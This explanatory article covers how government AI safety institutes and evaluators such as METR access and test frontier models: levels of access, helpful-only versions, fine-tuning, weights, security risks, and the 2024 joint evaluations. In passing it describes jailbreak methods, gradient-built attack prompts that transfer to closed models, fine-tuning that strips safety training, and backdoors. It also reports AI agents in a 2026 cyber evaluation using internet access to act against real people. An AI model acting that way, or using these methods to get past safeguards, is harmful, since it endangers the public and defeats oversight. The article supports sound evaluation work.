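# How government AI safety institutes access and evaluate frontier models

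## What an AI safety institute is and how it tests a model

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and advises its government on their dangers. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest existing capability. Where they can, they test a model before the company that trained it, known as its developer, releases it to the public.

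Most institutes are not regulators, which can demand information from companies and punish them for breaking rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI staff write that they are not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. But the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. The European Commission's AI Office is the main exception, because it does an institute's work and also enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

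Safety institutes are harder to distinguish from standards bodies, which write agreed technical specifications for an industry. AISI hopes the good practice it works out with developers could later inform formal standards, but it does not issue them. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and its job includes helping companies write voluntary standards.

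Intelligence agencies do their own work on AI. The US National Security Agency has an AI centre separate from NIST's, and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists the two centres as separate authors. NIST's centre leads the unclassified evaluations, though it also works with the intelligence agencies on methods. An institute differs from a private evaluator partly because it is closer to the secret parts of government. METR, one such evaluator, is a non-profit that tests frontier models by arrangement with their developers. Much of the testing is otherwise alike. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside organisations that had helped it check for key risks.

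### The main institutes and their changes of name

| Body | Start | Parent department or host | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models; studies risks and safeguards |
| United States: CAISI | Announced November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Tests American and foreign models; supports voluntary standards |
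| European Union: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Writes guides to testing |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Researches testing methods |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Researches and evaluates AI risks |
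| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funds and directs research on AI risks |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Coordinates research at universities and other partners |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordinates existing state laboratories |
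| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitors and tests models; advises ministries |

Most of these bodies belong to an international network that compares testing methods. They vary widely as testers, and most publicly documented tests of unreleased frontier models come from Britain and the United States.

Both of those countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks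 to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government as saying that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". AI Now, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, which it believes carry their own security risks.

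AISI's tests do not seem to have changed much when its name did. Chemical, biological and cyber misuse were already its top priorities in October 2024. After the name change, AISI kept publishing studies on topics well outside narrowly defined national security, including whether chatbots misinform voters and why models flatter their users.

The American change went further. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025) read this as a move from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised national security standards that would not limit innovators. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present mandate,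 which still covers voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The mandate also includes assessing rival countries' models, including searching for hidden backdoors, and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, a task with no counterpart in AISI's published mission.

The title of that NIST page is the centre's third name, which AISI used for its American partner in October 2026. The centre is the same body under all three names. NIST keeps its announcements in one continuous series and lists CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, among the renamed centre's news. The name probably changed because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump told the executive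 branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition of the technology. The order therefore gives no reason to think that the centre now tests a different kind of system.

### From training to release

The AI models that institutes test are very large files of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The weights are set through training, in which the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and the model predicts what comes next. After each batch of text, a program adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Training takes weeks or months, and at intervals the developer saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint.

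After this first stage, a model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and refuse harmful requests. The developer then adds filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and controls on who may open an account. The refusal training, filters and account controls make up the model's safeguards.

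A developer usually releases a model by letting customers use it through a website or a paid API while keeping the weights on its computers. Some developers publish the weights instead, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Because of this sequence, the model an institute tests may differ slightly from the one the public gets. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were careful to write that they had tested "a version of" OpenAI's o1, and AISI later tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Waiting for the final model would remove the doubt but leave hardly any time to test. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar "proxy" model, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how similar the proxy must be to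 the final model.

### One evaluation, from first contact to report

AISI described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024, and called parts of it a work in progress. The first step is to choose which models to test. AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide. It acknowledges that this rule could miss other systems that pose a risk.

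The institute and the developer then have to agree on which dangers to test for, which version of the model the testers will see, and for how long. In the United States, these talks take place under voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had signed agreements with five companies by May 2026. The tests of o1 covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the two institutes had access for a limited period before release.

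Because that period is short, AISI does as much as it can before the model arrives. Its staff write the tasks and scoring rules, work out how well human experts or earlier models do on the same tasks, and draft the report, including the form of its headline statements. Research directors and outside advisers review all this in advance. AISI compares the practice to preregistration in the sciences, where researchers record their plan before they see any data. Testers settle the exact prompts and settings later, since they can only tune those on the model itself.

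AISI wants access to two versions of the model, the one customers will get and a "helpful-only" one that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. It also wants to switch the other safeguards on and off, train the model further itself, talk with the developer's engineers, and see the results of the company's internal tests so that it can check its own against them. AISI considers all of this necessary for good work, but a developer with no legal duty to provide it may grant less.

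To protect developers' secrets, AISI gives each major company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, and restricts information to named staff. In return, it seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the testing sessions, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them, even unintentionally.

The tests themselves come in three tiers, and a worrying result in one leads to the next.

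1. The light tier is automated. The model works through large sets of questions and practical tasks, and another AI model marks many of the answers against a guide that experts wrote. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
2. In the standard tier, which lasts one to two weeks, staff work by hand to draw out the model's best performance and devise new attacks on its safeguards. The first part of this is what testers call elicitation.
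3. The elevated tier can take several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, and AISI may run a human uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as an internet search.

A typical hacking task in the automated tier is a "capture the flag" exercise. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, then give the model some tools and have it try to break in. The model succeeds if it returns the flag, so no human needs to judge the attempt. The format suits quick testing, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated results alone. AISI also says it is an open question whether the automated tier reliably identifies the models that need heavier testing. If it missed one, the evaluation of that model would end too early.

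Testers must also contain the model while it works. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, with staff watching runs in real time and tighter limits on internet access.

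After testing a model, the institute shares its results with the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before the company released the model on 5 December 2024, and a public report followed thirteen days after the release. The report contained no finding that o1 was safe. AISI does not certify models as safe because it considers the science of testing too young for that.

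Many results are never published in full. When AISI was new, techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that the institute would keep detailed results and methods private to stop anyone from gaming the tests. Findings do circulate within government, and the UK government lists national security partners and foreign counterparts among the recipients. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. The assessments of particular models that NIST announced between April and October 2026 were of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Outsiders have far less information for judging how well the institutes test American models before release.

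### Two disputed claims

Some critics claim that public testers cannot keep pace with the rising cost of training frontier models. Two papers make similar arguments, though neither quite establishes the point about cost. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the American centre, writes that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. An institute has to run a model, not train one, so a tenfold rise in the cost of training need not make a test ten times more expensive. The cost of a thorough test matters more, and it may be rising for a different reason. AISI found in 2026 that models score differently on its tasks when testers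 allow them more computing time.

The other claim is that testing constrains a few large developers and leaves smaller firms untouched. It has some support, because AISI's rule for choosing models favours the developers that spend most on computing, and only a few companies have American agreements. But testing is a weak constraint, if it is one at all, on a company that volunteers and may ignore the result. An institute can also test a model without an agreement with its developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had published its weights, so it no longer needed the developer's consent. By then, advice to hold the model back would have come too late.

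## Kinds of access to a model and what each allows

CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 but could not rely on help from the model's developer. Testers of an unreleased American model may be able to talk to its engineers but never hold the weights. A developer can grant or withhold each kind of access separately, so saying only that an institute "had access" to a model means little.

Security researchers classify access by how much of a system a tester can see. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights, and grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and other information about how the developer built the model and uses it. These labels don't indicate whether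 the model has safeguards, which matters a great deal to institutes. Access to a model without safeguards is still black-box if testers can only send it questions and read its answers.

### Querying the finished product

The most limited access a developer can offer is to the product that its customers will use. Testers send it prompts and record the answers, which shows how the complete system behaves with its filters on. This is the right system to test when the question is whether an ordinary user could get dangerous help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that such results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

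The causes of that behaviour stay hidden. If a request for help with a cyber-attack produces nothing useful, the tester often can't tell whether the model withheld the answer, a filter blocked it, or the model lacked the knowledge to give one. Results can also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent by using tools and carrying out long tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testers who receive the model without the developer's harness may therefore underestimate what the product can do.

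Even querying carries some risk for the developer, because a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Once a model is on sale, an institute's access adds little to this risk, since any customer can send the same prompts. Before release, a leak about what the new model can do is probably a bigger risk than distillation.

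### Versions with safeguards reduced or removed

Suppose testers give a model 100 hazardous tasks. The model refuses 90 of them, attempts the other 10 and completes 8, for a score of 8%. The developer then supplies a helpful-only version, which attempts all 100 and completes 80. The table compares this model (A) with a second model (B) that never refuses but has little skill. All the numbers are invented.

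| Model and version | Refused | Attempted | Completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, finished product | 90 | 10 | 8 | 8% |
| A, helpful-only | 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B, finished product | 0 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| B, helpful-only | 0 | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The finished products get the same score, although A could do ten times as many of the tasks as B. Anyone who got around A's refusals would have a far more dangerous tool than B. Testing the helpful-only versions exposes the difference because they don't refuse tasks, so they fail only the ones they can't do.

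Testers without the second version could count only the tasks that A attempted, but those ten are probably a poor sample of the hundred, because a model is likely to refuse the most plainly dangerous requests and attempt the milder ones. The result, eight out of ten or 80%, happens to be correct in this example. Testers can also try to trick the finished product into answering, but that takes time, and a failure might only mean that they hadn't found the right trick.

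A developer can remove some safeguards and leave others in place. If the developer removes only the filters, model A might still refuse most of the 90 tasks because of its refusal training. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies give CAISI versions with "reduced safety guardrails", which could mean that they remove only the filters or the refusal training as well. Removing the refusal training may also change the model's abilities slightly, so careful testers would first compare the versions with and without it on harmless tasks.

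The danger for the developer is that someone else could get hold of the unguarded version. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that lets software use a paid model, and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. A key to a helpful-only model would have been much more useful to a criminal.

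### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Customers may see only a summary of it. Unlike the final answer alone, the full text can show testers whether a failed hacking attempt came from a lack of skill, a broken tool or a decision to give up. It may also include a remark that the model is probably being tested.

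The text is useful evidence but an incomplete record of what happened inside the model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions did not tend to match how the models had reached those decisions. That research concerned older models that explained themselves on request, but the same caution seems sensible here.

Developers have reason to guard a model's full reasoning, since it would probably be more useful than answers alone for training a rival's model. Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access and put raw reasoning on the second, above ordinary answers. The second level also includes log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next word. Testers can use them to see how close a model came to answering when it refused, but they also help anyone who wants to copy the model. Researchers have already extracted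 part of a commercial language model by querying it.

### Fine-tuning and the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. It lets testers find out how much work an attacker would need to do to remove the model's refusals, and whether the model has dangerous knowledge that it doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Testers who can't fine-tune may mistake a suppressed ability for a missing one. This error would be most serious for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish or that customers can fine-tune.

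A tester can fine-tune a model on the developer's computers without holding the weights. The risk to the developer is that a malicious tester could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. If the tester works on a separate copy, customers' versions should be unaffected, but the altered copy would still be dangerous if it escaped.

Full access to the weights allows more powerful searches for failures. A program can calculate gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the model's output. The program can follow these gradients step by step to build a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Such prompts often look like nonsense, so a person typing questions would rarely find them. Attackers don't always need the target's weights, though. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind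 of search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

Testers with the weights can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, by checking whether it answers conservatives and liberals differently. The auditor can collect examples of even-handed answers by asking questions, but cannot rule out a biased one. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably hasn't represented the user's politics in a form that would let it pander to them. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a set of even-handed answers, although the methods are imperfect and a different program might succeed.

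Losing control of the weights is the worst outcome for the developer of a closed model. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### Documents and staff

Testing a model can't answer some questions about the developer's work, such as whether the training data included the test questions, what the company's own tests found, and what it changed as a result. Documents and conversations with engineers can answer these questions, and internal results also help outside testers avoid repeating work. Without this information, testers may find a fault and not know where it came from.

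Documents also make other kinds of access more useful. Fine-tuning, for example, works well only with the right settings, which a developer may have spent weeks or months finding. Without those settings, an institute could fine-tune the model poorly and conclude that it is safer than it is.

The developer risks losing trade secrets here. A competitor who learned the training method might build a similar model without stealing any files whose transfer a computer could detect. Engineers already take such knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

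### Time, computing and premises

Developers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user may send in a given period, and these can restrict testing even when access is otherwise generous. For example, a hacking test with 100 tasks, ten attempts at each, and 1,000 requests per attempt would need a million requests. At 100 requests a minute, it would take almost seven days of continuous running, plus time to review results and fix any faults in the set-up. Testers with only five days would have to drop tasks or make fewer attempts, and either choice would make the findings less certain.

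Computing also costs money. Developers can supply it free, which helps testers with small budgets but gives developers some control over the size of the test.

Secure premises protect the model but are less convenient for testers, who may have to travel there and work without their usual tools. Fewer of them may be able to go. Secure premises also appeal to governments that want to test with secret material. The American agreements allow tests in classified settings, where CAISI can presumably use questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking, which it could not safely type into a company's ordinary system.

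### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can prove that a fault exists but can't, without further assumptions, prove that there is none. The choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. Testers can't examine the filters separately from the model, and when they find a problem, they learn little about how to fix it.

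White-box access helps with each of these difficulties but doesn't guarantee an answer. The paper itself calls thoroughly explaining the inner workings of large models an open challenge. White-box access may therefore give testers far more data than they can interpret, at least within a pre-release test of a few weeks.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* reaches a milder conclusion, that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It recommends this access partly because it carries fewer risks, and asks in which contexts auditors need more. The two papers are more compatible than their emphasis suggests, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

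When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had mainly involved black-box access and a few documents. Since then, in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. For an institute that mainly wants to know what a model can do, a helpful-only version and the raw reasoning probably provide most of the benefit, and neither requires the developer to hand over weights. The argument for white-box access is stronger when an institute is checking for a hidden backdoor, because testers could question the model for years without finding the trigger.

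### The security objection and RUSI's matrix

Developers object that every extra form of access is another way for secrets to leak. The objection suits companies that would prefer less scrutiny. Casper and colleagues note that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated. But the public also has an interest in security, because the theft of a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyber-attack would harm people beyond the developer's shareholders.

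Hurel and colleagues tried to make this argument more specific with a matrix that rates how much different types of access contribute to different types of risk. The matrix came out of three workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, held in late 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the British defence think tank they work with. A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. The table gives part of the matrix, with a dash where the original has no rating.

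| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying the method | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
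| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The remaining columns cover misuse of the model's abilities, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the agreed period. Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall and that querying and evaluation results are among the least risky, though no kind is free of risk. They therefore recommend matching the protection to the particular threat, which would make it harder for a developer to refuse all deeper access on general security grounds.

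The ratings come from expert judgement and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. An institute might protect secrets better than a small non-profit, but it might also attract more determined spies. The "high" rating for bypassing safeguards by querying is also hard to use, because every customer has the same opportunity after release. The matrix has no separate row for access to a helpful-only version, which is perhaps the form of access institutes have the strongest case for.

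### Testing a model without holding it

Most proposed compromises keep the weights on the developer's computers and let testers do more with them there. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, testers send a program to the developer's system, where it works on the model's internals and returns only the results. Deciding which results are safe to return is hard. Releasing a small share of the weights would probably do no harm, but releasing each weight multiplied by the activation that feeds into it might be much worse, because anyone who also knew the activations could divide them out and recover the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

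Another proposal is to give testers a mock model and mock data to keep. They would write and debug their tests on these, then submit the finished tests to run on the real model. This should save time on the real model, though testers may not know what to look for until they have seen how it behaves.

Testers could instead work at the developer's offices, in a secure room with full access to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites. Contracts would add further protection. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under non-disclosure terms and conflict-of-interest rules, and US law backs some of those rules with penalties.

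Hurel and colleagues add more technical controls, including logins that expire automatically, computing environments that block exports, and secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that other software on the machine can't read. They also recommend logging test sessions and reviewing patterns of queries. These measures may conflict with AISI's request that developers not log its sessions. Perhaps the tester or a third party could keep the logs and open them only if they suspect a leak.

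Casper and colleagues believe such measures could reduce the risk to a level comparable to that of practices companies already accept. This is plausible for on-site work, since employees have much the same access. It is less certain for remote access, because Casper and colleagues describe designing a secure and flexible system for it as an open research problem. Two years later, Hurel and colleagues still found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models, and described companies' decisions as ad hoc.

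### What institutes receive and what METR saw at Anthropic

Institutes are known to receive pre-release models and, in CAISI's case, versions with reduced safeguards. The European Commission also has the legal power to request access. Public reports give much less detail about how many days, requests or documents the institutes get in practice.

METR got unusually deep access of a different kind to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and drew on around fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.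 METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for.

In this assessment, METR had to rely on scores that Anthropic had produced, because it did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR saw developer records that institutes are not publicly known to get, but it could not run its own tasks, which is the core of an institute's work.

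METR used those records to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which it could not have done by querying them. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Part of the evidence was the dates when unreleased models became available to most staff, which outsiders can't learn from product launches.

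The access also let METR check a public statement against a private one. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR also read an unpublished version, which gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect.

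Readers could not check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

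Earlier redactions had mattered less. Sato wrote that the cuts to METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. The subject may explain much of the difference, since a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information that competitors want. If so, deeper access will often produce findings that are better informed but harder for the public to verify. This is less of a problem for a government institute, which can show ministers evidence that it can't publish, but the public would still have to trust the institute.

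While METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

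## What counts as testing before deployment

Institutes often call their work "pre-deployment testing", but many frontier models are deployed more than once. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers can, and selected partners may get access in between. "Deployment" can mean any of four events.

| Event | Who can now use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
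| First use inside the company | Staff, and other AI systems the company runs | Retrain the model, limit its tools or withdraw it |
| Release to trusted partners | Selected organisations, usually to secure their own systems | End the partners' access, or change the model before a wider release |
| Public release | Any customer | Change the filters, replace the model or withdraw it |
| Release of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Publish a better version, but not recall the copies |

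A developer can skip some of these events or combine them. Suppose staff start using a model in January, partners get it in March, the public gets it in May, and the weights go online in July. Testers who examine the model in February and testers who examine it in June could both truthfully call their work pre-deployment. The February test comes before partners get the model but a month after staff began using it. The June test is too late to protect the first customers but early enough for the testers to advise against publishing the weights.

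Laws don't settle whether "deployment" includes a developer's internal use of a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. In practice, testers have used the word more narrowly. Most outside evaluations have examined checkpoints through an external interface, without access to the systems in which the developer's own staff use the model, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

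### Cases that strain the definition

Developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). An institute that tests such a model just before launch therefore reaches it before customers do, but after the company's staff have started using it. The developer might reply that its staff were only trying the model out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a system as internally deployed once it is performing tasks and generating value for the company. But giving a model real programming work is also a good way to test it, so this distinction would be hard to enforce.

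The internal version can also be more dangerous than the product. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use helpful-only versions for research and may let a model change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A test of the finished product, with its filters on and none of these permissions, would show little about what the model could do inside the company.

Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026 but not to the public, and Maheshwari and colleagues report that it had been available inside the company for at least six weeks before the announcement. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes an evaluation of its hacking ability from that spring. Any test AISI ran then was "pre-deployment" in the sense of preceding public release, so the label is almost uninformative. It would be more useful to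 know whether the tests came before the selected organisations received the model, and whether they came before Anthropic's staff began to rely on it.

If a developer keeps training a checkpoint after an institute tests it, the test happened before deployment by any definition, but the deployed model differs slightly from the tested one. Further training could add skills, and it could strengthen refusals or accidentally weaken them. A small change probably doesn't matter and a large one calls for a new test, but someone has to decide which changes are large. Kwon and Casper read the EU rules as letting the developer judge whether a change is "material" enough to require reassessment.

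Staged release raises the opposite problem, because the model may stay the same while its users change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted public access and hosting on the developer's own systems among strategies that may suit different levels of risk. Testing that was adequate for 50 vetted companies may not be enough for millions of anonymous customers, who will try many more ways around the safeguards. Developers also can't count on the stages happening in the planned order. Meta limited access to LLaMA, but a leak made the weights public.

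Any fixed testing period, such as the 30-day window in US Executive Order 14409, therefore depends on which event starts or ends the count. An institute could avoid most of the confusion by stating which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were in place, and who was already using the model when testing took place.

### The first joint tests, in 2024

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Their first results appeared on 19 November 2024, in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic had received the institutes' findings before it released the model on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had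 run separate, complementary tests.

The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes also tested the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. Only CAISI published findings on biology. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, the upgraded Sonnet scored about the same as the comparison models and mostly well below human experts. When CAISI gave it biological software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

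The second report, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, followed on 18 December 2024. It covered three of the four domains, leaving out safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and health and homeland security officials helped with the biology tests. The report compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, o1 performed about as well as these models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved.

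In the machine-learning test, the model had to improve another AI model's speed or quality. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means an improvement as large as the greatest humans had achieved.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
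| CAISI: machine-learning improvement | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

All four of December's comparison models had also been in the November test, where none scored above 36% on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. A month later, one of them scored 46%. On machine-learning improvement, the best of them fell from 57% to at most 49%. The tasks, the set-up or the scoring may have changed, the institutes may have used a different version of Sonnet the second time, or chance may explain part of it. Whatever the cause, these changes were about as large as many of the gaps between models, so the numbers need careful reading. The institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

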